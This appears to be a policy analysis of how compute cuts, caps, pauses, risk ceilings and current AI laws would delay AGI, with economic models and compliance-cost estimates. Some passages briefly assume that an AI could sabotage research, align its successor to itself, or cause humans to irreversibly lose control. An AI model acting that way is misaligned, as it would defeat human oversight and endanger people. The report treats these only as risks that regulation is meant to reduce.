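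Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an economic model of how far AI researchers could replace compute. In this model, research speed depends on labour and compute, and extra labour helps less and less if compute stays fixed. With a standard formula and one plausible setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That ceiling is proportional to compute if doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. Even after a tenfold cut in compute, progress could then be up to about three times as fast as it is today.

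Stopping the growth of compute can cause a short delay or a very long one, depending on when it happens. In a run of the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters, the automated coder arrives in 2030 if nothing intervenes, and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder doesn't arrive until 2039. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, about a year late, but superintelligence then takes another four years.

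The 2029 freeze delays the automated coder less because a freeze only removes future growth in computing power. By 2030, developers would have missed three years of growth under the earlier freeze but only one under the later freeze. If the AI Futures Project's newer forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, even a freeze at the start of that year would have little time to slow development before that milestone.

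### A lasting tenfold cut

A cut takes compute away immediately, so it can still have a large effect late in AI development. A 2026 adaptation of the AI Futures Model estimated the effect of permanently cutting a company's research compute by 90 percent. Research compute here means everything the company uses for experiments, AI agents that do research, and final training runs, all cut by the same proportion. The median slowdown factor was about 6, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The compute floors that Lifland and colleagues propose would leave companies the equivalent of about 10 percent of their compute for making models more capable, so a cut of roughly this size is a realistic case to study.

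The core of the model is two equations:

E' = T · S

S' / S = R / S^b

E is the capability of the company's best model, measured by the effective compute used to train it, and E' is how fast E is rising. T is the training compute the company uses per year. S is software efficiency, meaning how much each unit of compute achieves with current algorithms. R is research effort, and b is how much harder each software improvement makes the next one to find.

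Many other models instead multiply all the compute a company has used for training by its current software efficiency. That works badly for a sudden cut in compute. Dividing the total by ten would treat the company as if it had lost the models it had already trained, while leaving the total unchanged would treat every new algorithm as if it also improved past training runs. In the equations above, a better algorithm only improves later training.

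Cutting T tenfold makes progress ten times slower at first. Progress then partly recovers because researchers keep improving the software while capability rises slowly, so each year of training adds proportionally more. The recovery ends when E and S grow at the same rate.

How far progress recovers depends partly on m, the factor by which the company's research effort falls. This factor is probably less than 10, because research depends on people as well as compute and the company can drop its least promising experiments first. The company also has less compute for training, so it needs better software to reach the same capability, and software gets harder to improve as it gets better.

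The two effects combine as follows. Let N be the slowdown factor after the recovery. When E and S grow at the same rate, that rate equals T · S / E. The company now has a tenth of the training compute and progresses at 1/N of the speed, so its software at any given capability must be 10/N times as efficient as it would have been without the cut. This makes further improvement (10/N)^b times harder, on top of the lost research effort:

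N = m · (10/N)^b, which gives N = (m · 10^b)^(1/(1+b)).

The formula gives sensible results at both extremes. If ideas barely get harder to find, b is close to 0 and N is close to m, so only the lost research effort matters. If they get harder very quickly, b is large and N approaches 10, because better software can do little to make up for the lost training.

With m = 4 and b = 1, N is the square root of 40, or 6.3. The company needs software 10 / 6.3 = 1.6 times as efficient at each level of capability. Improving it is therefore 1.6 times as hard, and the company has a quarter of the research effort. The table gives N for some other values, which are illustrations, not estimates.

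| Research effort divided by | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.3 |

Most of the uncertainty in the published range comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. How much research effort depends on compute for experiments is also an important input, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. The timing of the cut matters less than it does for a freeze. If the cut comes two years before the automated coder, the median factor falls only to about 5. The model may underestimate the slowdown because it treats all training as one continuous run. Real companies sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the compute.

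*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a simpler assumption and gets a smaller slowdown. It assumes that the pace of progress at a given capability is proportional to the square root of research compute, so a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress by a factor of about 3.2. The model doesn't track training and software separately, so it can't directly represent a company's need for better software to make up for smaller training runs.

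The factor of 6 compares two companies whose compute and staff have both stopped growing, one with a tenth of the other's compute. Most forecasts assume that compute and staff keep growing, so multiplying them by 6 underestimates how long a company would take after such a cut. Suppose a forecast that assumes growth puts two milestones 12 months apart, and that freezing compute and staff would stretch this to 20 months. A tenfold cut in compute with no later growth would then stretch it to 6 × 20 = 120 months, while multiplying the original forecast by 6 would give only 72.

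If compute instead resumed growing fivefold a year after the cut, the company would fall at most 17 months behind, and the same two milestones would be at most 29 months apart. The cut is the same size in both cases, so a regulator who wants a long delay must also prevent compute from growing afterwards.

### Caps on compute

A cap is a fixed limit. It can apply to the total number of operations in a training run or a given period, or to the speed of the hardware a developer may own. A hardware cap might allow each developer five H100s, an Nvidia chip that AI companies use widely. Unlike a cap on operations, a hardware cap lets a developer perform more operations by running the same chips for longer.

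Algorithmic progress gradually weakens any fixed cap on computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate is a factor of about 3.5, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2 to 37.

Suppose AGI would require 100 times as much compute as today's largest training run if algorithms stayed the same, and a government caps training runs at today's level. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers reach AGI in ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years. Without the cap, compute would also grow fivefold a year and developers would reach AGI in 1.7 years, so the cap delays AGI by 2.5 years. But if algorithms improve 60-fold a year, developers reach AGI in 1.1 years with the cap and 0.8 without it, a delay of about four months.

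A government could keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve, but developers might eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

These calculations assume that the cap doesn't affect algorithmic progress, but a strict enough cap would slow that too. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, investigated how strict the cap would need to be. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about pauses.

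Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. For each innovation, he added up the operations used in all of the original paper's training experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run.

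He then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. About half would have fit under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he concludes the same about export controls. He thinks the calculation may overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully.

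The requirements are rising quickly, however. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett says that caps at that level might slow algorithmic progress. Such caps would be between a hundredth and a tenth of the compute used for frontier models in 2025.

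His individual entries suggest that a cap would already have a larger effect than the overall figure of one half implies. Eight of the innovations date from 2024, and each took at least 2.76 × 10^21 operations, more than GPT-2's training. None of them would have been possible under the GPT-2 cap unless researchers had found ways to test them with less computation. The figures for the hardware cap are less informative about recent work, because 13 of the 36 papers, including all eight from 2024, don't give enough information to estimate the hardware used.

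Eight H100s, each running at 30 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, together perform 2.4 × 10^15 operations per second. The median innovation from 2024 took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so its experiments would take roughly 1.6 years at that speed. The most demanding one would take roughly five years. Researchers could still make these discoveries under the cap, but they would probably have to either wait a long time for results or run much smaller tests.

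### Why the catalogue and the slowdown model disagree

Barnett's catalogue measures whether researchers could have made each discovery under a cap, while the slowdown model estimates how quickly discoveries would arrive. A company can test one promising idea on eight chips, but it may need to test a hundred ideas to find one that works. The catalogue covers only successful, published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, early exploration, the research that each paper builds on, and later tests of whether an innovation still works in larger models. Barnett acknowledges these gaps and suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute they use beyond what they publish.

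The two limits also apply to different amounts of compute. A cap of eight chips per research team might allow thousands of teams to work in parallel, so the field could still try many ideas. In the slowdown model, a company loses nine tenths of its research compute, including the compute for its AI researchers, and has to spread the rest over all its projects.

Even if Barnett is right that caps barely affect algorithms, progress towards AGI could slow down considerably. Suppose a tenfold cut in compute didn't reduce research effort at all, so that m = 1. With b = 1, the slowdown factor would still be the square root of 10, or about 3.2, because the company would have less compute to train its models and would need better software to compensate. Barnett's study concerns only the discovery of algorithms, so it doesn't contradict this part of the model.

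How much a compute limit would slow research depends heavily on whether discoveries made on small models also work on large ones. Epoch AI considers this question central to the related debate over whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips. If the most important advances can only be shown to work at large scale, the low figures in Barnett's catalogue understate the compute researchers need, and a limit would slow them substantially. If small experiments reliably predict results at large scale, researchers could adapt to a strict limit fairly well. The catalogue can't settle this, partly because it gives every innovation equal weight. The half that would have survived includes the transformer, which probably contributed far more than most of the others.

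The evidence also leaves out much of what frontier companies do now. Barnett couldn't include innovations that companies keep secret, and he excluded post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training used much less compute than pretraining when he wrote, so research on it may have needed less compute as well, but he notes that this could change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Most of the innovations he studied also come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Under a lasting cap, researchers would probably look for different innovations, especially ones that take little compute to test and help small models most. Barnett therefore thinks a government trying to control algorithmic progress would need other measures alongside the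 cap, such as laws that regulate the research directly.

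## How the regulator's goal changes the length of the delay

A cut in compute slows a developer by the same amount whether the regulator wants safer AI or only later AI. The goal matters because it affects which rule the regulator chooses. Some rules cause a delay of predictable length, while others cause one that depends on how quickly developers learn to make AI safe.

### Four options for slowing the frontier

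In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed four options for American law, ordered from the simplest to administer to the hardest. They would introduce the options roughly in that order, but use only one of the middle two.

The simplest regulation is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. This suits a regulator whose only goal is delay, because a company can't shorten the pause by making its models safer.

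The next option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but the publication rule removes most of the reason to pass one off as the other, because competitors would get any advances for free. The customer share only delays AGI, and the safety share is included for a regulator who cares what happens during the delay.

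A third option is to delay using new models for AI research, perhaps by nine months. This slows progress and postpones the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. The option could appeal to regulators with either goal.

The last option, the risk ceiling, comes closest to good regulation because a company can satisfy it by becoming safer. The company might switch to algorithms that are ten times less efficient but easier to control, or withdraw a model that it catches misbehaving. Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run ceiling ideal, but they warn that companies will pressure the assessors and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A delay-only regulator could also abuse a ceiling by appointing assessors who never find anything safe enough.

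### A model that includes safety research

The models in the previous section leave out safety research, so they can't show how a risk ceiling differs from a plain limit on compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model that includes safety research. The model follows a single developer from the automated coder to TED-AI, two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, so it covers the last stretch of development and ends somewhat beyond AGI.

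The developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In slightly simplified form, three equations describe what follows:

F' = φ · √(xK)

S' = a · σ · y

hazard = (h + k · F') · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, which rises from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at TED-AI, and F' is how fast F rises. K is the developer's total compute, x is the share the developer gives to capability research, and φ is the productivity of that research, which grows as better models help with it.

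The stock of safety knowledge, S, grows by σ a month when safety research gets its usual share of compute. A larger or smaller share multiplies that growth by y. The main uncertainty is a, the productivity of safety research. Gan's central assumption is that a is 1. If it is 0.5, the same work produces half as much knowledge. Whatever the developer learns this month also protects every later model.

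The hazard is the monthly rate at which humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't already lost it. It comes partly from operating the current model for a month (h) and partly from each step to a more capable one (k). Both parts grow with capability and halve with each 0.69 increase in safety knowledge.

Slower progress means more months at each level of capability but the same number of steps, so if safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would usually add danger. Under that assumption, minimum compute shares that delay TED-AI by a year in Gan's scenario would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A lag on research models with a similar effect on dates would raise it by 17 points, because it keeps the developer longer at the most dangerous levels. A delay-only regulator would disregard this added danger. A good regulator wants extra time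 only if someone can use it to reduce the danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for an extra year or two for the same reason.

The scenario's main numbers are judgements from an example that Lifland and colleagues made up to explain their proposals. The stretch takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, which a risk ceiling would reduce to about 40 percent. A rival would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader. Gan adds other assumptions, including that compute doubles every six months regardless of the law, and that developers normally give 50 percent of it to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. He then chooses σ so that a year of ordinary safety research at the start reduces the chance of takeover from 75 to 40 percent.

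### Rules that fix the date

Safety knowledge doesn't appear in the equation for capability. So if a law fixes how a developer must divide its compute, the success of its safety research affects the danger but not the date TED-AI arrives. The same is true of a pause of fixed length or a lag on research models.

Gan adjusted each of these rules until it delayed some milestone by about 12 months, so the 12-month delay is an input to the model. The model can also be used to calculate the delay under the settings that Lifland and colleagues suggested. In the scenario, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year even if models don't improve. Total research effort by month T is therefore proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. At full speed, the developer reaches TED-AI in month 18, which takes 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of effort.

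A developer that pauses for the first 12 months misses the first unit of effort and has to make it up later. It finishes when 2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83, which gives T = 23.2 months. A 12-month pause delays TED-AI by only about 5 months because the developer resumes with four times as much compute. If the developer instead kept working with 5 percent of its compute rather than 50, its research would run at 1/√10 of full speed, so it would need √10 × 1.83 = 5.8 units of effort, which takes 33 months.

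| Rule | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| 12-month pause, starting at the automated coder | 5 months |
| 12-month pause, starting 10 months later | 8 months |
| Nine-month lag on models used for research | 8 months |
| 5 percent of compute for capability research throughout | 15 months |
| The same, if safety work helps capability as much as another 5 percent would | 10 months |

These delays follow from Gan's equations and depend heavily on compute growing throughout. The 5 percent share therefore causes a much shorter delay than the previous section's slowdown factor of 6 would suggest, because that factor assumes compute has stopped growing. Compute growth during a pause also produces the catch-up afterwards. AI Impacts found that such catch-up was rare with other technologies. If the pause also discouraged companies from buying chips, more of the 12 months would remain as delay.

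A regulator who accepts these assumptions and wants only delay should prefer a lasting limit on research to a year-long pause. If only a pause is possible, a later one causes more lasting delay, because the developer has less time to catch up before reaching TED-AI.

### Rules that fix the risk

If the regulator sets a ceiling on the hazard, the developer has to stay below it, however long that takes. Gan's ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

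Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. To meet the ceiling, the developer has to make the model 57 times safer, which takes ln(57) = 4.05 units of safety knowledge. Safety research produces 0.086 units a month with its usual share of compute. Giving it all the compute multiplies this by only 2.74, because of diminishing returns, so the fastest possible rate is 0.236 units a month. The developer therefore needs at least 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

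The regulator may also have promised not to fall behind a rival. In the scenario, development can then last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the rival needs to catch up. At the assumed productivity of safety research, the minimum is 17.2 months, which is within this limit. If safety research is twice as productive, the minimum falls to 8.6 months. If it is half as productive, the minimum rises to 34.4 months, and the regulator has to break one of the two promises.

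The developer would have spent 18 months reaching TED-AI anyway, so these minimums are not delays. The delay depends on how much of the safety work the developer can do while capability research continues.

Growing compute makes it possible to do a lot of both. Suppose the developer spends the first τ months entirely on safety research and then starts developing more capable models. Its compute has grown by a factor of 2^(τ/6), so it can follow the original development path, τ months late, with a correspondingly smaller share. Gan calls this the replay identity:

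(x / 2^(τ/6)) · K(τ + u) = x · K(u)

Here u is the number of months since development started. The left side is the compute the late developer uses for capability research, and the right side is the compute it would have used at the same stage if it had not waited. After a year of safety research, the developer can follow the original path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Most of the rest can go to further safety research.

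The developer must also allow for the danger of the last step, which doubles the hazard at full pace and raises the knowledge it needs from 4.05 to 4.74. With safety research at a constant share during the replay, it meets the ceiling if

a × 0.086 × (2.74τ + 18y) ≥ 4.74.

The first term in the brackets is what the developer learns before development starts, and the second is what it learns during the 18 months of development. If safety research is twice as productive as assumed (a = 2), the developer can satisfy this without waiting (τ = 0). It needs y = 1.53, which takes about 21 percent of its compute. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so TED-AI arrives on time, but customers get 29 percent instead of 45.

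At the assumed productivity, the shortest wait that works is about four and a half months, and customers then get nothing until TED-AI arrives. A good regulator might still prefer a longer wait. Gan finds that, among plans of this kind, customers lose least over five years with a wait of 7.5 months.

Developers might not prepare this well. Gan also simulates a developer that runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute to safety research. He chose the ceiling so that this developer would be delayed by exactly 12 months at the assumed productivity. At full speed, the hazard would first exceed the ceiling in month 13, so this developer does most of its extra safety research late. The table compares the delays in months, including the smallest delay that Gan's 17.2-month calculation allows.

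| Productivity of safety research | Minimum under the ceiling | Ceiling, safety research first | Ceiling, slowing only when necessary | Fixed compute shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0 | 0 | under 12 | 12 |
| As assumed | 0 | 4.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Half | 16 | 23 | 33 | 12 |
| A quarter | 51 | 63 | 76 | 12 |

Gan's main comparison of the rules gives shorter delays than the table for the developer that slows only when necessary: 25 months when safety research is half as productive and 52 months when it is a quarter as productive. In that comparison, he adjusts how dangerous the models are so that full-speed development always carries a 75 percent risk, while the table keeps the models equally dangerous and changes only the productivity of safety research.

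Delay under a ceiling also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. If that were the risk at full speed and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, then by the formula above the developer could reach TED-AI without delay, but only if almost all the customers' compute went to safety research. When Gan tests lower risks, Gan also lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the required productivity doesn't change.

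### Which regulator causes more delay

A regulator seeking safety can therefore cause several times as much delay as one that imposes a fixed 12-month slowdown, or it can cause no delay at all. A regulator seeking only delay could choose a longer slowdown, and with unlimited power it could ban capability research forever, which would cause at least as much delay as any risk ceiling. The comparison matters when politics limits what either regulator can impose.

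Under those conditions, a delay-only regulator's best choice depends on how it expects safety research to go. If it expects the research to go badly, it should support a strict risk ceiling, even though others designed the ceiling for safety. If it expects the research to succeed quickly, it should insist on a fixed limit.

Uncertainty about how productive safety research will be makes the expected delay under a ceiling longer. Suppose safety research is equally likely to be half or twice as productive as assumed. Under a ceiling, a developer that does safety research first would be either 23 months late or on time, for an average delay of about 11 months. That is more than double the 4.5 months at the assumed productivity, and close to the 12 months under fixed shares.

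The two rules also give developers different incentives. Under a ceiling, a company that finds a better way to control its models can release and improve them sooner. The same discovery wouldn't shorten a pause of fixed length, so a company under a pause has more reason to spend the time preparing to catch up. A ceiling may therefore make safety research more productive than Gan's fixed values of *a* allow, and so shorten the delay it causes.

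The longest delays in the table also assume that the regulator keeps the ceiling even when it increases the total risk of catastrophe. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the developer that slows only when necessary spends years operating dangerous models at a hazard just below the limit, and its total risk rises from 75 to 95 percent in Gan's main comparison. A good regulator who noticed this would replace the ceiling, perhaps with compute shares, which lower the risk by 15 percentage points in the same case. A regulator who checked only the monthly hazard could cause the full delay while increasing the total risk.

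Gan's results on what a regulator can guarantee support the same conclusion. No rule can guarantee both the ceiling and the 30-month limit unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. Doing safety research first guarantees both if it is at least 69 percent as productive, but loses 13 percent of the value of five years of customer services. Gan leaves open whether any rule can guarantee both between 57 and 69 percent. A good regulator concerned about a rival therefore has to decide in advance which guarantee to give up. If it gives up the ceiling, its rule delays TED-AI by at most 12 months, like the fixed shares in the table.

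Lifland and colleagues disagree with Gan about when the extra time is most useful. Lifland and colleagues want most of the delay to come late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AIs can help with safety research. They criticise fixed compute shares because most of the time gained comes at relatively low capability. In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start, because the knowledge gained protects everything that follows. The best start moves substantially later, to month 9, only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models. Even then, waiting until month 9 lowers the final risk by only three percentage points more than starting immediately.

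### Limits that change with the evidence

A good regulator could set a limit on capability and raise it as evidence comes in, instead of choosing between a fixed date and a fixed level of risk. The MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study such rules mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits* and call them adaptive speed limits.

In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't reverse the decision. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and people learn which partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gives too little weight to the harm or gains too much from success. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows so far, and sets that as the maximum speed. The company can go slower without penalty.

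Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 60 percent chance of being safe, which would benefit society by 10 a year, and a 40 percent chance of being dangerous, which would do 30 a year in harm. Its expected value to society is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so the regulator forbids it for now. The company would bear only 5 of the 30 in harm, so it expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 and would build the system immediately. If a year of study will settle whether the system is safe, the regulator sets the speed limit at zero for that year. If the system proves safe, the delay is exactly one year; otherwise, the ban stays in place. A fixed two-year ban would delay a safe system for twice as long and then allow a dangerous one.

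Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what the company wants, no other rule in their model, including taxes, guarantees the regulator a better result than a limit on how fast the company scales up. The company is more eager than society to scale up, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, that choice also benefits society. The regulator therefore only needs to prevent the company from going too fast.

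They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only such rule that the regulator will still want to keep at every later date. A fixed pause doesn't have this property. If good news arrives halfway through, a good regulator will want to end the pause, and companies that expect this will stay ready to restart. A delay-only regulator wouldn't want to end it early, so its pause might last longer in practice than an identical pause imposed for safety.

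The model can also include safety work by allowing a harmful technology to become beneficial over time, though more slowly if it has already reached a large scale. Waiting then has a second benefit, which is to give safety work more time, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. The theorems don't specify how long the delay lasts, because that depends on how fast the evidence arrives.

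If-then pacing is a simpler way to tie a restriction to evidence. The law names a capability in advance and imposes the restriction only if an AI reaches it. If AI progress stalls before then, the rule causes no delay. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the automated coder milestone. They disagree about whether it should start immediately, partly because they disagree about how close that milestone is.

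The delay depends greatly on what triggers the rules. In Gan's scenario, rules that leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research would delay TED-AI by 12 months if they started at the automated coder. The developer reaches the halfway point in capability only at month 15, with three months of full-speed work left. If the same rules started then, they would delay TED-AI by less than four months. Lifland and colleagues worry about starting too late, because AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has reached the automated coder. A delay-only regulator would avoid this problem by starting now. A good regulator might also accept some unnecessary early delay to avoid starting too late and to gain experience running the rules.

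### When a rival keeps going

These delays all apply to a single developer. The estimate that American rules alone could delay AGI by at most a year or so is based on how soon China would catch up, but China could catch up with a leading developer that has halted and still not have reached AGI.

Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a follower that starts six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, with copying accounting for about 81 percent of its initial progress. If the leader halts at the automated coder, the follower catches up after 12 months. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. If the leader never resumed, the follower would reach TED-AI around month 48 under these equations, whereas the leader would have reached it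 in month 18 without the halt. The world's delay would be about 30 months, even though the leader's advantage lasted only 12.

That result depends on the follower's own research being weak, which is inferred from Lifland and colleagues' judgements about China's lag and catch-up time. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would reach TED-AI at month 24, so even a permanent halt by the leader would delay TED-AI by only six months. A delay-only regulator acting alone should therefore care a great deal about how much the follower depends on copying, because the two cases differ by two years.

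A rival can also change which rule a good regulator prefers. When both countries race, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the follower keeps racing but the leader adopts the risk ceiling, the probability rises to 97 percent, because the ceiling slows the leader late on and lets an equally capable but less careful follower catch up. With a 21-month lag on research models instead, the probability is 87 percent. With compute shares of 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, it is 41 percent. A good regulator who believed these figures would choose a rule that fixes the date, just as a delay-only regulator might. The figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when either reaches TED-AI. If the follower's development remains dangerous after that, the compute shares lower the risk only from 99 to 86 percent.

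An agreement between the two countries could last longer than a unilateral pause, but compute growth also limits how long it can last. Suppose both countries stop capability research for up to 36 months but keep buying chips. If the follower secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. If it restarted after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. As the pause continues, each country has less time to detect cheating and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring.

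Gan assigns illustrative values to winning, cooperating and monitoring. With these values, monitoring becomes too expensive in month 18.9, when the time the follower would need to catch up falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it means the countries would never agree to the pause.

The goal of the agreement affects how long it can last. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and can verify it, cooperating becomes safer and cheating less tempting, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. After either pause, both countries would use the compute they had gained to make up some of the lost time. On the scenario's figures, the leader would reach TED-AI about 9 months late after the shorter pause and about 14 months late after the longer one.

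## What AI laws cost developers, in money and in time

Most of the rules discussed so far are proposals. The laws that frontier developers face in December 2026 are much milder, and none requires developers to get permission before training a model. They mainly require documents, tests and reports, so any delay they cause comes mostly from compliance cost.

### What the current rules can stop

The EU AI Act was still the world's most comprehensive AI law in September 2026, according to Mondaq. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company must then also test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious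 incidents.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but it doesn't approve models in advance. A company that loses the European market can keep training models elsewhere.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes no such power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander writes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, check whether their models could help cause mass casualties, tell the government about dangerous results, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers.

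The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) describes an earlier version, which covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. That version required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters and allowed the state to sue for $10 million to $30 million. The version the governor signed is closer to California's law and has lower penalties.

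The federal government relies on voluntary schemes. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government early access to their models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order states that it is not intended to create mandatory licensing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the access period as 30 days before deployment.

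The administration finished the testing framework by August but has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies don't have to publish the results or even say whether they took part. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order still sets up substantial infrastructure, including classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency runs. A later law could make these existing tests compulsory.

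In September, six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments include internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

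The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Much of the accord's cost is therefore still to come.

| Rule | Power to stop training | Power to stop a release | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
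| EU AI Act | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Documents, tests, security, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | A published safety policy, risk checks, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | Much the same as California |
| June 2026 executive order | None | None, though a company may agree to wait | Voluntary early access for up to 30 days |
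| White House Accord | None | None | Voluntary controls and audits |

Congress could add to this list with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that covers developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The original version would have blocked new state duties in those areas, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

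Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and many voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that the states may still act faster than Congress.

The 30-day review delays only a release, so it may have little effect on when AGI arrives. A company loses at most a month of sales, and less if it would have spent part of that month on its own tests anyway.

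A company can also decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. Anthropic didn't submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Mondaq calls a first for a major model.

### Estimates of the cost

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its proposed AI Act listed the tasks the law would create and estimated the time and money each would take. For a high-risk AI system priced at €170,000, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and that an outside check, if needed, would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, that is 5 to 9 percent of the system's price.

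The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reached a much higher total in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It calculated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures objected that the think tank had applied their highest estimate, a 17 percent overhead, much too widely. They had meant it only for high-risk systems, and only for companies that didn't already meet any of the law's requirements.

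This dispute has little bearing on AGI. High-risk systems are products such as software for hiring staff. The 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models; lawmakers added those later.

Alexander estimates the cost for frontier developers. He starts with two non-profits that already run the kind of tests the American laws call for, and guesses that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research about $15 million. He assumes $25 million a year for a big company because it pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, and $25 million is a thousandth of the lower figure.

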